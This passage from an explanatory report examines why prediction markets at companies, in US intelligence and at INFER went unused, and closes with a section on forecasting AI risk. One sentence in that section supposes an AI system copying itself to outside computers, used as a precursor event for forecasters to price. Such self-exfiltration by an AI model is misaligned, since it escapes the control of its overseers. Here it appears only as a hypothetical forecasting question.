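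The market also lacked a permanent owner. IARPA develops methods that other agencies are supposed to adopt and run. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ended in 2020. As at Google, running a permanent service was not the job of the people who built the market, and nobody had budgeted for it after they finished.

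### Twenty-five interviews

Samotin and colleagues wanted to know why analysts had ignored the two programmes. Between June 2021 and May 2022, they interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and knew the programmes at first hand. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and half had at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the answers under five explanations drawn from earlier scholarship, and an answer could count under more than one:

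| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not find probabilities useful |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and readers did not know the programmes' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to learn a new tool |
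| Opacity | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

The top three figures represent 15, 14 and 12 of the 25 interviewees, so their order means little. The gap between them and the bottom two, which represent 2 people each, is large enough to be meaningful.

Some political obstacles concerned rank and blame. A junior analyst's trade affects a market as much as a senior analyst's, which one interviewee called "disruptive". Another thought that middle managers would fear a lasting record of where they had been wrong. Others pointed to how the agencies are organized. One interviewee remarked that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," as no agency has the task of introducing new methods across all the others.

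Those who cited a lack of interest complained of more than officials' dislike of numbers. One argued that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had asked what they could measure instead of what policymakers needed to know, and a third said officials meant to read the forecasts but did not get to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, makes much the same criticism of the tournaments. It explains that IARPA wanted to measure accuracy, so it chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, which made them less relevant to policy.

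The third possible explanation is that the agencies had done little to publicise the results of their own research. One former analyst said of the market, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all," and had assumed its traders didn't have enough work.

Most interviewees who cited a lack of interest thought it would be easy to fix. They wanted a senior "champion", someone who controlled money or who would ask for the crowd's forecast at briefings. One said that including a few of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, would make other offices want the same. Sixty per cent of interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality.

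### What the interviews can bear

The researchers asked how to make sure that new forecasting initiatives outlast the research stage, and inferred an obstacle from each answer, rather than asking directly what went wrong. A recommendation to find a champion is easy to count under lack of interest, but hardly anybody asked that question would think to recommend a clearer method. When the researchers asked separately what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most answers concerned how the platform worked or who was in the crowd. The 8% may therefore understate how much opacity mattered, and Samotin and colleagues allowed that people might have had stronger views on it if they had used the tools more.

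The sample leaned towards people who already knew about forecasting. The researchers approached contacts from earlier forecasting projects and from their own academic work, and some interviewees then suggested colleagues. The sample probably missed officials who had looked at the market and decided it was a waste of time. All three researchers had published with Mellers and Tetlock. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was probably unrepresentative and that the interviews recorded perceptions, not causes.

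Ciocca and colleagues' report for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House offers less independent support than it seems to. It also draws on 25 interviews with officials and former analysts, and most or all of them are probably the same interviews, since Horowitz worked on both studies and some remarks appear in both.

Most of the report's interviewees said they preferred percentages to phrases such as "moderately likely", which they took to mean anything from 50% to 75%. Since 2015 official guidance has tied "likely" to a range of 55–80%, which Ciocca and colleagues consider too wide. Although the interviewees' preference seems at odds with the idea that officials have no interest in probabilities, the two are compatible. An official may prefer "30%" to "unlikely" when reading about a possible coup and still have no decision that depends on the probability.

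Ciocca and colleagues also asked their interviewees to estimate the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74%.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Part of that optimism probably came from Britain, where the government had launched a platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, ran it as a prediction poll on an unclassified network. Participation was voluntary, and forecasters were ranked by accuracy but won no prizes. According to Ciocca and colleagues, The Economist reported in April 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November the total had reached 19,000.

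Ciocca and colleagues presented Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, mainly praising the number and variety of its forecasters. These measure participation, and analysts ignored the American market even though it had more than three times as many people and ten times as many forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues gave no figures for Cosmic Bazaar's accuracy and no example of a British report or decision that drew on it. Samotin and colleagues suggested studying it to learn how the design of such a programme affects its implementation. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar was still running in 2026.

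### INFER

The American successor began outside government as Foretell, a public forecasting site that mostly covered technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, ran it. In February 2022 Foretell became INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risks), run by a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies, together with Cultivate Labs, the vendor founded by Inkling's Adam Siegel.

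INFER seemed to have what the earlier market lacked, since the National Intelligence Council had announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again. The public site was to be the first of three, with two more for civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence agencies to follow in 2022. It is unclear whether either of those opened. In February 2024, the policy research institute RAND announced that INFER had become the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024).

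In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make the programme the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). By August 2026 the programme had ended. RAND keeps a read-only archive of the site, which includes no closing date or reason for the closure.

| | Intelligence Community Prediction Market | Cosmic Bazaar | INFER, later the RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
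| Who ran it | IARPA and, for a time, the National Intelligence Council | British government | University of Maryland laboratory, then RAND, both with Cultivate Labs |
| Opened | 2010 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Method | Market in points | Prediction poll | Prediction poll |
| Who could forecast | Staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | Officials in Britain and several allied countries | Public |
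| People | 4,300 | 1,300 by April 2021 | 3,433 |
| Forecasts | 190,000 | 19,000 by November 2021 | 200,901 |
| State in 2026 | Closed since 2020 | Unclear | Closed |

INFER's organisers tried to address the complaint about irrelevant questions. Its *2023 in review* describes workshops in which staff helped government officials break a broad issue into smaller questions that a crowd could forecast. For example, a concern about a rival's progress in computing might become separate questions on chip exports, factory openings and research spending. Forecasters also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote 183,752 explanations, nearly one for every forecast. Officials who wanted the reasoning behind a probability could now read it.

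The evidence that anyone used the forecasts comes from the organisers. According to RAND's archive, the crowd's estimates informed RAND's own research and policy analysis, and INFER wrote of bringing an outside perspective to government decisions. Neither names a decision that the forecasts changed. Officials gave some time to a workshop, apparently more than they gave the classified market, but that is not evidence that they changed a policy.

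INFER's fate also bears on the theory that a forecasting platform needs only a champion. Jason Matheny, who had introduced IARPA's tournament to prospective bidders in 2010, was RAND's chief executive when it took over the site. Few people could have been more sympathetic, but he ran the organisation that produced the forecasts, and the interviewees had wanted someone senior among the officials who would receive them.

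The Federation of American Scientists' memo had suggested RAND's platform as one of two candidates to build a new forecasting programme for the Director of National Intelligence. It also asked for a regular review of how forecasts had influenced decisions, which none of the American programmes seems to have had. RAND's researchers have continued to argue for forecasting without a platform of their own. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to analysts' existing methods.

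## Why accurate forecasts went unused

The prediction markets at Hewlett-Packard, Google and Ford closed even though their forecasts beat the alternatives. American intelligence analysts also had a market that beat the alternatives, but its accuracy did not persuade them to consult it. People who have run or studied such markets blame the small value of the forecasts, the choice of questions, the managers, the law, or the lack of anyone responsible for keeping the market going. Each explanation implies that a different kind of market should have lasted, so comparing the cases provides a rough test of the explanations.

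### What a better forecast is worth

Yagudin and colleagues listed four conditions that a company market must meet: it must be cheap to run, give decision-makers more value than it costs, attract enough good traders and do little harm to morale. Whether its value exceeds its cost depends on how often its forecasts change a decision.

Suppose a company will earn $10 million from launching a product if it is ready, and lose $8 million if it is not. If the chance that it is ready is p, the expected profit from launching, in millions of dollars, is

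10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

which is positive when p is above 44%. The managers think p is 80%, so they plan to launch and expect to make $6.4 million on average. If a market lowers the estimate to 70%, the expected profit drops to $4.6 million and they launch anyway. The new estimate may be much more accurate, but it was worth nothing to the company. If the market lowers the estimate to 35%, launching would lose $1.7 million on average, and cancelling saves that amount.

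To value the market before it opens, the managers have to average over the prices it might produce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will settle at 35% and a 90% chance that it will settle at 85%, which averages to their present estimate of 80%. The market is then worth a tenth of $1.7 million, or $170,000, far more than the $1,000 to $40,000 of staff time it might use. If the chance of a 35% price is only 1%, the market is worth $17,000 and may not repay its cost.

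A biased price can do harm. At Google, a contract on meeting a deadline that traded at 0.60 corresponded to a true chance of about 33%. Managers who trusted that price would launch and lose about $2 million on average. A company therefore needs many resolved questions to learn how its own traders err before it can safely rely on a price near its decision threshold.

The example also assumes that the managers have a real choice. Yagudin and colleagues doubted that this was common. Sales forecasts are crucial only in the few industries that make goods just in time. Managers of a late project may take the same steps to catch up whatever the forecast. For other questions, outside prices already provide most of the answer. For example, a Californian firm thinking of moving to Texas can look up salaries and property prices there.

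They also roughly estimated that employees' trading at Google had cost between $50,000 and $15 million in wages, with a best guess of $1.5 million. That best guess comes to only about $5,600 for each of the 270 markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, and some of the time might have been wasted anyway. A single decision like the cancelled launch would have paid for all of the markets. If Google's market was not worth its cost, that is probably because its prices so rarely changed what anyone did.

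Cowgill and Zitzewitz planned to measure the benefit of prediction markets directly by choosing at random which of Google's goals would get one, then checking whether the company met more of those goals. They gave up the experiment after calculating that, with so few suitable goals, it could detect only an implausibly large effect.

A small company may not find enough traders. According to a reader's comment on Yagudin and colleagues' report, Schwarz has recommended internal markets only for companies with more than 10,000 employees. In a typical month, about one Google employee in 190 traded on Gleangen. At that rate, a company of 10,000 would have about 50 traders and a company of 1,000 about five. Koch avoided the problem by inviting people individually.

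How much a market improved on the official forecast does not fully explain how long it lasted. Koch's market ran for more than five years, although it reduced its experts' mean squared error by only 8–9%. Ford closed its market, although its sales forecasts had a quarter less error than those of professional forecasters. Koch's manager valued the market as training, however, so the cost explanation fits these cases better if a market's value includes more than its forecasts.

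Sempere, one of the report's three writers, thought more broadly that if these markets were as good as advertised, they would have spread, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would already be using them. Google's own market, Gleangen, had in fact been open for a year and a half when he wrote this in October 2021, though Google did not publicise it until December. Even so, Gleangen's small influence on Google's managers supports his doubts about the value of such markets. Yagudin disagreed with the principle that good methods spread, because companies neglect plenty of good management techniques.

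### Questions that settle cleanly

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, nearly always advises organisations not to set up an internal market or tournament, even when their leaders are keen. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he explains that forecasters want a fair contest, with short, dated questions whose answers nobody can dispute. His example is whether, before a certain date, North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles. A leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Story thinks these questions "overlap a bit, but not that much", and that making the contest more attractive to forecasters makes the answers less useful.

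A question that sounds clear may change its meaning once someone writes it precisely. Yagudin and colleagues gave the example of which party will control the US Senate. The organiser has to decide how to treat a 50–50 split, in which the vice-president breaks ties, and how to count independents who side with one party. Some senators also vote against their own party on important bills. Asking who will hold more than half the seats would settle all this, but traders would then be forecasting something slightly different from control.

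In the launch example, the company profits if the product is good enough for customers. That is hard to settle in a market, so the organiser asks instead whether the team will release it by 30 June. Suppose traders correctly put the chance of release at 90%. If half of such releases turn out to be good enough, the chance of a profitable launch is 45%, almost exactly at the threshold. It is 27% if only 30% are good enough, and 63% if 70% are. The decision therefore depends on the share of releases that are good enough, which the market does not estimate.

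Story's other main objection is that somebody has to suspect a problem before they can write a question about it, so a system that only answers narrow questions can't warn of a risk nobody has thought of. Schwarz reached a similar view of public exchanges. He first listed early warning among the benefits of prediction markets because the Metaculus question on Covid-19 had led him to cancel a trip. He told Collier that he later removed it from the list because a story must already be well known before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price.

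Schwarz also said that people at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, consider a lack of good questions one of their main bottlenecks. He considers a question good if a skilled forecaster's view keeps changing with further research. On many questions, every competent forecaster reaches the same answer after half an hour of reading, and a manager could have found that answer without a market.

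Story's argument fits the intelligence agencies, where officials complained that the questions were irrelevant, and Google's language-model contest, which covered Google's products and not its rivals'. It fits company markets on sales and deadlines badly. Planners at Hewlett-Packard and Ford needed sales figures, which give a market question a clear answer. The Microsoft manager who asked Proebsting for help wanted to know when his software would be finished, and the market addressed that question. A mismatch between questions and decisions therefore better explains why forecasts went unused in strategy and foreign policy than in decisions about stock levels and deadlines.

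Story does think forecasting contests are useful for finding people with good judgment. He recalled that skilled forecasters gave him valuable advice during the pandemic, mostly on Twitter and in private messages and documents rather than through their official forecasts. He acknowledged that he has an interest here, since he works at the Swift Centre, where a panel of proven forecasters writes briefings on a single large topic. He also suspected that the forecasting community was flattering itself when it blamed bureaucratic politics and ignorance for the neglect of its methods.

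### What managers stand to lose

Hanson is the best-known advocate of a political explanation. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), he wrote that when he tried to sell internal markets, companies usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate but still weren't interested. He concluded that organisations use forecasts for purposes other than learning about the future.

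A large project needs a coalition of supporters, and its champion does not want a late change in the forecast to break that coalition up. If the project fails, a record showing that colleagues had predicted the failure makes the champion easy to blame. Managers also want staff to think that a deadline is achievable but at risk, so that they work harder. Staff who saw a public price of 5% would think effort was useless, and at 95% they would think it was unnecessary. Hanson added that companies often prefer overconfident managers because they push their teams harder and deliver more overall.

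Some of these motives serve the company and others only the manager. Yagudin and colleagues quoted Hanson's example of a hiring committee whose leader may want to choose "the best person for their coalition in the company". A market on which candidate would perform best would make that harder to hide. Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Why don’t more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006) that markets would make it too obvious that most managers can't predict the future. He also worried that they would hurt morale by turning a large share of traders into "losers" when companies want everybody to feel part of the plan.

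In *The Emergence of Prediction Markets Within Business Firms*, an economist who studies historical betting on politics found the Microsoft deadline market strange for a related reason. The economist could see why senior people wanted the information. But a company sets an artificial deadline and puts a boss in charge of it to direct people's work, and a market on whether the boss will fail seemed to undermine both the deadline and the boss's authority.

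The strongest evidence for the political explanation is a short passage in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft. They knew of four companies where senior management had asked for an internal market to be closed or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a debacle that they expected most readers to have heard of, though they could not name it.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggested that executives may not have wanted a clear early measure of a project's quality. Without one, outsiders learn how good the project was only from its results, and a poor result can be blamed partly on a weak economy or a strong competitor. Management may instead have already known about the trouble, in which case the market mainly spread the news among staff, whose optimism may have been useful to the company.

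The remaining possibility is that the market created inside information, the danger Varian saw at Google. A listed company would then have to restrict its employees' trading in its shares or tell shareholders about the problem early. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, also thought that insider-trading rules might discourage companies from trying such markets. A lawyer could recommend closing one out of caution rather than to protect a manager.

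Four closures are hard to interpret without knowing how many other markets forecast trouble and stayed open. Most deadline markets probably forecast trouble sooner or later, since at Google the outcomes that the company wanted came true in only about a fifth of cases. Many closures would therefore follow a bad forecast by coincidence. It is more telling that senior management asked for these four. Chief executives may want markets to reveal bad news that middle managers hide from them, as one reader of Yagudin and colleagues' report suggested, but they can also have bad news of their own to hide from boards and shareholders. A senior patron, which Berg recommended at Microsoft, might therefore not have saved these markets.

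Inside information can't explain every case. Koch is privately owned and intelligence agencies have no shareholders, yet analysts still ignored the intelligence market. Hewlett-Packard and Intel, both listed companies, ran markets on sales. They kept the legal problem manageable by limiting who could trade, which left the markets with few traders.

Sempere thought the success of forecasting software from companies such as People.ai counted against Hanson's view, because it suggests that companies don't object to accurate forecasts in themselves. A reader replied that such tools are less threatening because they don't show every employee a forecast that contradicts the boss. Sempere answered that some of them do forecast things managers are supposed to understand, such as project timelines and staff turnover.

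Both explanations may be right. Managers seem to tolerate accurate forecasts they receive privately but resist the same forecasts when the whole company can see them and knows that colleagues produced them. A company could test this by comparing an open market with one whose prices only the responsible manager can see, but there is no record of any company doing so.

The political explanation fits the Microsoft managers who resented schedule markets and the Waymo vice-president who wanted less information to circulate. It also fits Koch, whose long-lived market covered outside events that nobody at the company was responsible for. It explains less well why forecasts were ignored when no manager's project was at stake. For example, Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks for more than ten years, but according to Schwarz in Asterisk, they have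 had "minimal institutional impact".

### Did the law stand in the way?

A commenter on Yagudin and colleagues' report thought everyone was overlooking the main obstacle, which was that real-money prediction markets were mostly illegal in the United States. The commenter argued that the law kept serious companies away, so the software stayed clumsy and few people learned to use the forecasts. On this view, if thousands of legal contracts on disease had been trading, public-health officials could not have ignored the prices, just as central bankers cannot ignore the stock market.

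Sempere replied that the law had been less of a barrier in Europe, and that the CFTC probably had no authority over play-money markets inside companies. A company could perhaps even pay winnings as bonuses. Hewlett-Packard had paid its traders real money in the 1990s. The law blocked the public version of Google's first market, but it does not explain why managers ignored the internal one.

The legal barrier has largely fallen since 2024, which allows a better test. JD Supra's *Prediction Markets Permit Employees to Wager on Anything at Any Time* reports that the CFTC has taken a hands-off approach under the new administration, and puts trading in 2025 at about $28 billion, less than half of Lux and Sapozhnikov's figure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*, monthly volume rose from $1.2 billion to more than $20 billion within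 a year.

In a 2026 analysis of how useful this trading was, Schwarz collected about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed those on sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and similar subjects, then used his company's AI tools to sort the rest by the benefit they might offer. He considered 6,797 markets, or 3.5% of the total, potentially useful.

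| Possible benefit | Markets | Trading volume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks, such as wars | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Few traders on health and climate |
| Interpreting news, such as its effect on the chance of a recession | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% of volume is on US interest rates, which others already forecast |
| Anticipating policy, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Most volume is on a few famous questions |
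| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds of volume is speculation about the Epstein files |
| Producing new information, such as which AI model will lead | Some dozens on AI | $25 million on AI | Questions too short-term and poorly measured |

Schwarz found healthy demand for prediction markets only as a way to monitor risks. Newspapers increasingly quote market prices, so professionals who never visit the exchanges see them. He thought energy traders and shipping companies had benefited most clearly from markets on the 2026 Iran war, but he named no firm that had changed its plans because of them.

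The weakness on health is striking because Kalshi had offered what experts were asking for. When it opened in July 2021, it ran weekly questions on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold, which they then did. Schwarz saw no sign that a hospital system or public-health agency had adopted the forecasts.

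More trading did not reliably improve accuracy either. Among markets that lasted 90 days or longer, only about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. Schwarz found no significant relationship for shorter markets. The accuracy of the useful markets stopped improving in early 2025, and their monthly volume fell from a peak of $534 million around the 2024 election to about $466 million.

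His judgment of what counts as useful is personal, and he runs a company that sells AI forecasts as an alternative. Also, most of his evidence on demand is that he didn't find users, who may have no reason to announce themselves. Finance Magnates' *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade* suggests some demand, since the non-traders may include people who come only to read the prices, though some may have signed up and lost interest. In a January 2026 survey of 53 specialists in US financial markets, nearly three-quarters expected the data to have tangible value for institutional investors, but their answers concern future use by people who already act on prices for a living.

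Schwarz conceded that about 18 months of heavy trading may be too short to judge a new kind of financial market. So far, removing the legal barrier has attracted enormous numbers of traders, most of whom bet on sport, but institutions have made little visible use of the forecasts. This is strong evidence that the law was not the main reason accurate forecasts went unused.

The case of the Google employee charged over his Polymarket bets suggests that legal exchanges may have made internal markets riskier. People can now bet on when a company will launch an app or when its chief executive will resign. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few of the more than 100 companies it contacted had explicit rules on such betting.

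### One enthusiast and no owner

Many company markets were started by one or two employees who ran them alongside their normal work. If this is why they failed, we would expect a market to close when its founder left or the trial money ran out, however good its forecasts were. Google's first market fits this explanation, since it closed after most of its founders had left. The intelligence market had a larger budget, but its sponsor did not consider running it permanently to be part of its job.

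Gleangen is the best test of how much an owner helps a market. It joined a permanent team at Google before its founder left and was probably still running four years later, which supports the idea that an owner helps a market last. But few Google executives used it even with an owner, and INFER closed despite having staff and a sponsor. The lack of an owner therefore explains why markets closed better than it explains why managers ignored them while they were open.

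The closure of a market after its founder left may also have been a symptom of managers' neglect of its forecasts. A company keeps its payroll system when the person who installed it leaves, because other people depend on it. When a market's founder left, apparently no manager depended on the forecasts enough to ask for a replacement. Where managers had refused to release staff, as they did with Gleangen's volunteers, the shortage of labour reflected their judgment of the market's value.

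Generous funding does not solve this problem. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked trader on Manifold estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The trader could not point to a case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved a decision on a goal those donors cared about. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed important decisions, but that much of the evidence was confidential. Outsiders can't check that evidence, so the dispute remains open.

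### How many pilots survive anyway?

Companies try many management tools and drop most of them, so the closures may not have had a special cause, though all these explanations assume one. One reader of Yagudin and colleagues' report wrote that most unfamiliar new practices take a lot of work to get right "or just die". The same may be happening with generative AI, even though it has far more money and executive attention behind it. Fortune (2026) quoted an adviser whose clients say they are in "pilot purgatory", running one trial after another without being sure what to do with the results.

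To tell whether companies drop prediction markets unusually often, one would need to know what share of ordinary company pilots are still in use after, say, five years. No study appears to have compared prediction markets with other tools that the same companies tried. Suppose researchers followed ten company prediction markets and none lasted five years. If half of ordinary pilots last that long, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, and prediction markets would clearly have a special problem. If a fifth do, the chance would be about one in nine. If a tenth do, it would be about one in three, and there would be almost nothing to explain.

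By one small comparison, the prediction market Gleangen did unusually well for a project that Google employees started in their 20% time. In his history of Google's two markets, Schwarz wrote that he had asked long-serving colleagues about other such projects, and none could name a significant one begun after 2015.

The general failure rate is a good reason to doubt elaborate explanations of why a small trial ended, but it doesn't explain why senior managers closed or limited four markets after accurate or at least unwelcome forecasts. Companies don't usually drop a tool for producing the information they installed it to produce. The failure rate also doesn't explain why analysts ignored the intelligence market for the ten years it was open.

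Lifland and Sempere each put a 25% chance on the main reason lying outside the four conditions in their report. Lifland assigned 15 of those 25 percentage points to the possibility that companies had been wrong to close their markets. He thought the main obstacle varied by organization. An average company was probably too unwilling to change and had too few interested employees, while a small charity made too few decisions to justify the effort of writing questions.

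In the cases below, nobody gave poor accuracy as the reason for closing a market. But most of the explanations come from people who ran or studied the markets, and managers who thought the forecasts were useless had little reason to say so publicly.

| Market | Accuracy | Who used it | Who ended it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, sales | Closer than the official forecast in 6 of 8 cases | Planners, by anecdote | Unclear | The Caltech collaboration ended |
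| Intel, sales | Up to 20% less error than the official forecast | Short-term planners | Unclear | None known |
| Microsoft, schedules | Very good, according to its organiser | Some project teams | Someone closed one market early; otherwise unclear | Some managers felt undermined |
| Google, Prophit | Better than experts on demand, far too optimistic on deadlines | Executives, once | Its remaining founder | No public launch, and the team had left |
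| Google, Gleangen | Roughly calibrated on 200 early questions | Staff planning their return to the office | Probably still running | Does not apply |
| Ford | Better than experts on sales, too optimistic on new features | Product planners, for two dropped ideas | Ford | None known |
| Koch | Slightly better than its experts | Managers learning to think in probabilities | Unclear | None known |
| Four unnamed companies | Forecast trouble; one project failed publicly | Unclear | Senior management closed or limited them | None published |
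| US intelligence agencies | Better than written reports, as readers understood them | Analysts, in perhaps 10 to 20 reports | IARPA | Running a finished system was outside its mandate |
| INFER, later RAND | Unclear | RAND's researchers and some officials | RAND | None given |

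## What the record implies for forecasts about AI risk

Internal prediction markets succeeded on questions that settled quickly, so their record is a fair guide to forecasting near-term AI risks, such as an agent leaking customer data next month, but a poor guide to forecasting distant ones, such as human extinction some decades from now. Ford's market forecast sales about two weeks ahead, Hewlett-Packard's and Google's markets forecast about a quarter ahead, and the classified intelligence market usually a year or less. None of these markets produced a ten-year forecast that anyone could score.

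Some questions about AI are hard to forecast even at short range. Schwarz told Collier that people's best forecasts about the future of AI are not much better than chance, while forecasts on macroeconomic questions are nearly perfect, though he gave no figures. A good forecast on a hard question would be valuable, but a market can only pool what its traders know, so trading won't reveal whether a safety technique will work on next year's models if nobody knows.

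Short-term questions also helped the earlier markets weed out poor traders. Google's prices improved mainly because people whose bets kept losing stopped trading. Forecasts of rare disasters provide far less feedback. Suppose an optimist gives each of 20 independent AI accidents a 1% chance of happening this year, and a pessimist gives each a 5% chance. The chance of no accidents is 82% if the optimist is right and 36% if the pessimist is right, so a year without accidents is only a little over twice as likely under the optimist's forecast. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 73 such forecasts, with no accident in any of them.

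Questions about deadlines probably carry over best from corporate markets to AI risk. An AI company might run a market among its staff on whether new security controls will be ready before the model that needs them. But if the staff are as optimistic about their own projects as Google's traders were, managers who trust the price will think the company is safer than it is.

### What a distant contract is worth

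Trading has a further problem when the answer is years away, because money in a contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Take a contract that pays 100 in ten years if an event with a 10% chance happens. The expected payment is 10. If interest rates are 5% and the exchange pays no interest on stakes, that payment is worth

10 / 1.05¹⁰ = 10 / 1.629 ≈ 6.1

today, and a trader who is sure of the 10% figure will pay no more than that.

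If the price reliably settled at 6.1, a reader could correct for interest by multiplying by 1.629. But the opposite bet loses value too. The "no" contract has an expected payment of 90, which is worth 55.3 today. Since a "yes" and a "no" together always pay 100, their prices add up to about 100, and "no" costs 55.3 only when "yes" costs 44.7. When the price of "yes" is anywhere between 6.1 and 44.7, this trader has no reason to buy either. The gap is small at the horizons of the earlier markets and grows quickly after that:

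| Time until a contract on a 10% event pays | The trader buys "yes" below | The trader buys "no" when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| 1 year | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 3 years | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| 10 years | 6.1 | 44.7 |

Interest doesn't explain every odd price. In late 2025, according to The Deep View, Polymarket put the chance that another company would buy the AI firm Perplexity by the end of 2026 at 41%, with Anthropic at 36% and OpenAI at 29%. The newsletter doubted these figures because any of the three would have cost an enormous sum. Over one year, interest could hold the price of an impossible event at about 5%, but not at 29%. Evidently too few careful traders were betting against these purchases.

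An exchange can close most of the gap by paying interest on stakes. Play-money sites have a similar problem, because points tied up in a ten-year contract can't be used to bet on next month's questions. Google's first market gave out new balances every quarter, so its traders would have had little reason to hold a contract for ten years. A market also has to stay open until its contracts pay out. If Google had opened a ten-year contract at the launch in 2005, it would have come due four years after the market closed.

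Traders bet on distant AI questions anyway. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* (2025) reported that traders on Manifold thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as a person, was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11–15%. A bet on an announcement is easier to settle, but OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it. Manifold's question is closer to what people want to know, but someone will have to decide what counts as AGI.

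### Events after which nobody can collect

A "yes" contract on human extinction pays only when its holder is dead, so it is worthless to the holder whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. The "no" contract pays 100 in every future in which anyone can collect, so at a 5% annual discount rate, a ten-year "no" is worth about 61.4 today to optimists and pessimists alike. Traders seeking a profit would not buy "yes" at any price, and they would not buy "no" while "yes" costs less than 38.6, because "no" would then cost more than 61.4. A price of 20 for "yes" would therefore give no information about the chance of extinction.

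A pessimist may prefer money now to money later, though, so a private loan can serve as a bet. Suppose an optimist hands over 100 today and the pessimist repays 200 in ten years if both are still alive. At 5% interest, 200 in ten years is worth 122.8 today, so the loan suits a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction in that time above about 19%. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to have the 200 when it is due. If the optimist asks for a deposit, the pessimist can no longer spend the money, which was the reason to make the bet. The loan can therefore work between acquaintances but not on an exchange, where traders are strangers.

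Forecasters can instead ask about events that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers. A market might give that a well-founded 20% chance. If one such incident in a hundred would lead to a catastrophe, the risk by that route is 0.2%, and if one in five would, the risk is 4%. The twentyfold difference comes from how often such incidents lead to catastrophe, which the market doesn't estimate, so a more accurate forecast of the incident wouldn't narrow it.

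Another approach is to reward people for predicting each other's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, where superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for events as far off as 2100. Since nobody could score those probabilities, part of the reward depended on how well each participant predicted the others' answers. As in Ford's later features markets, a participant then does best by guessing the prevailing opinion, which may be wrong.

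In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but they earned them on questions that were settled within months, and it is unclear how much those records should count for forecasts that far ahead.

### Who makes the forecasts and who reads them

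The main organizations making forecasts about AI risk are the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and a few government-backed platforms, one of which, INFER, has closed. They have little publicly verifiable evidence that a forecast has changed a decision.

Metaculus has also tried to make its forecasts more useful to policymakers by asking conditional questions, such as "if this policy passes, what will happen?" Schwarz wrote in Asterisk that users had not taken these up either, and that serious technical barriers discouraged forecasters. One likely barrier is that a conditional question is scored only if its condition comes true. If a policy has a 10% chance of passing, forecasters have a 90% chance of getting no score for their work.

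Conditional forecasts can also be accurate and misleading at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI incident this year. Parliament passes a safety law with a chance of 80% after such an incident and 5% otherwise. Serious harm follows an incident 30% of the time without the law and 15% with it. In a year with no incident, the chance of serious harm is 2% without the law and 1% with it. The law halves the risk in both situations, yet the correct conditional forecasts are:

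| Condition | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| The law passes | 12.2% |
| The law does not pass | 3.4% |

The law looks dangerous because it mostly passes in years that are already going badly. A minister who compared the two figures would conclude that the law increases the danger, when it reduces it.

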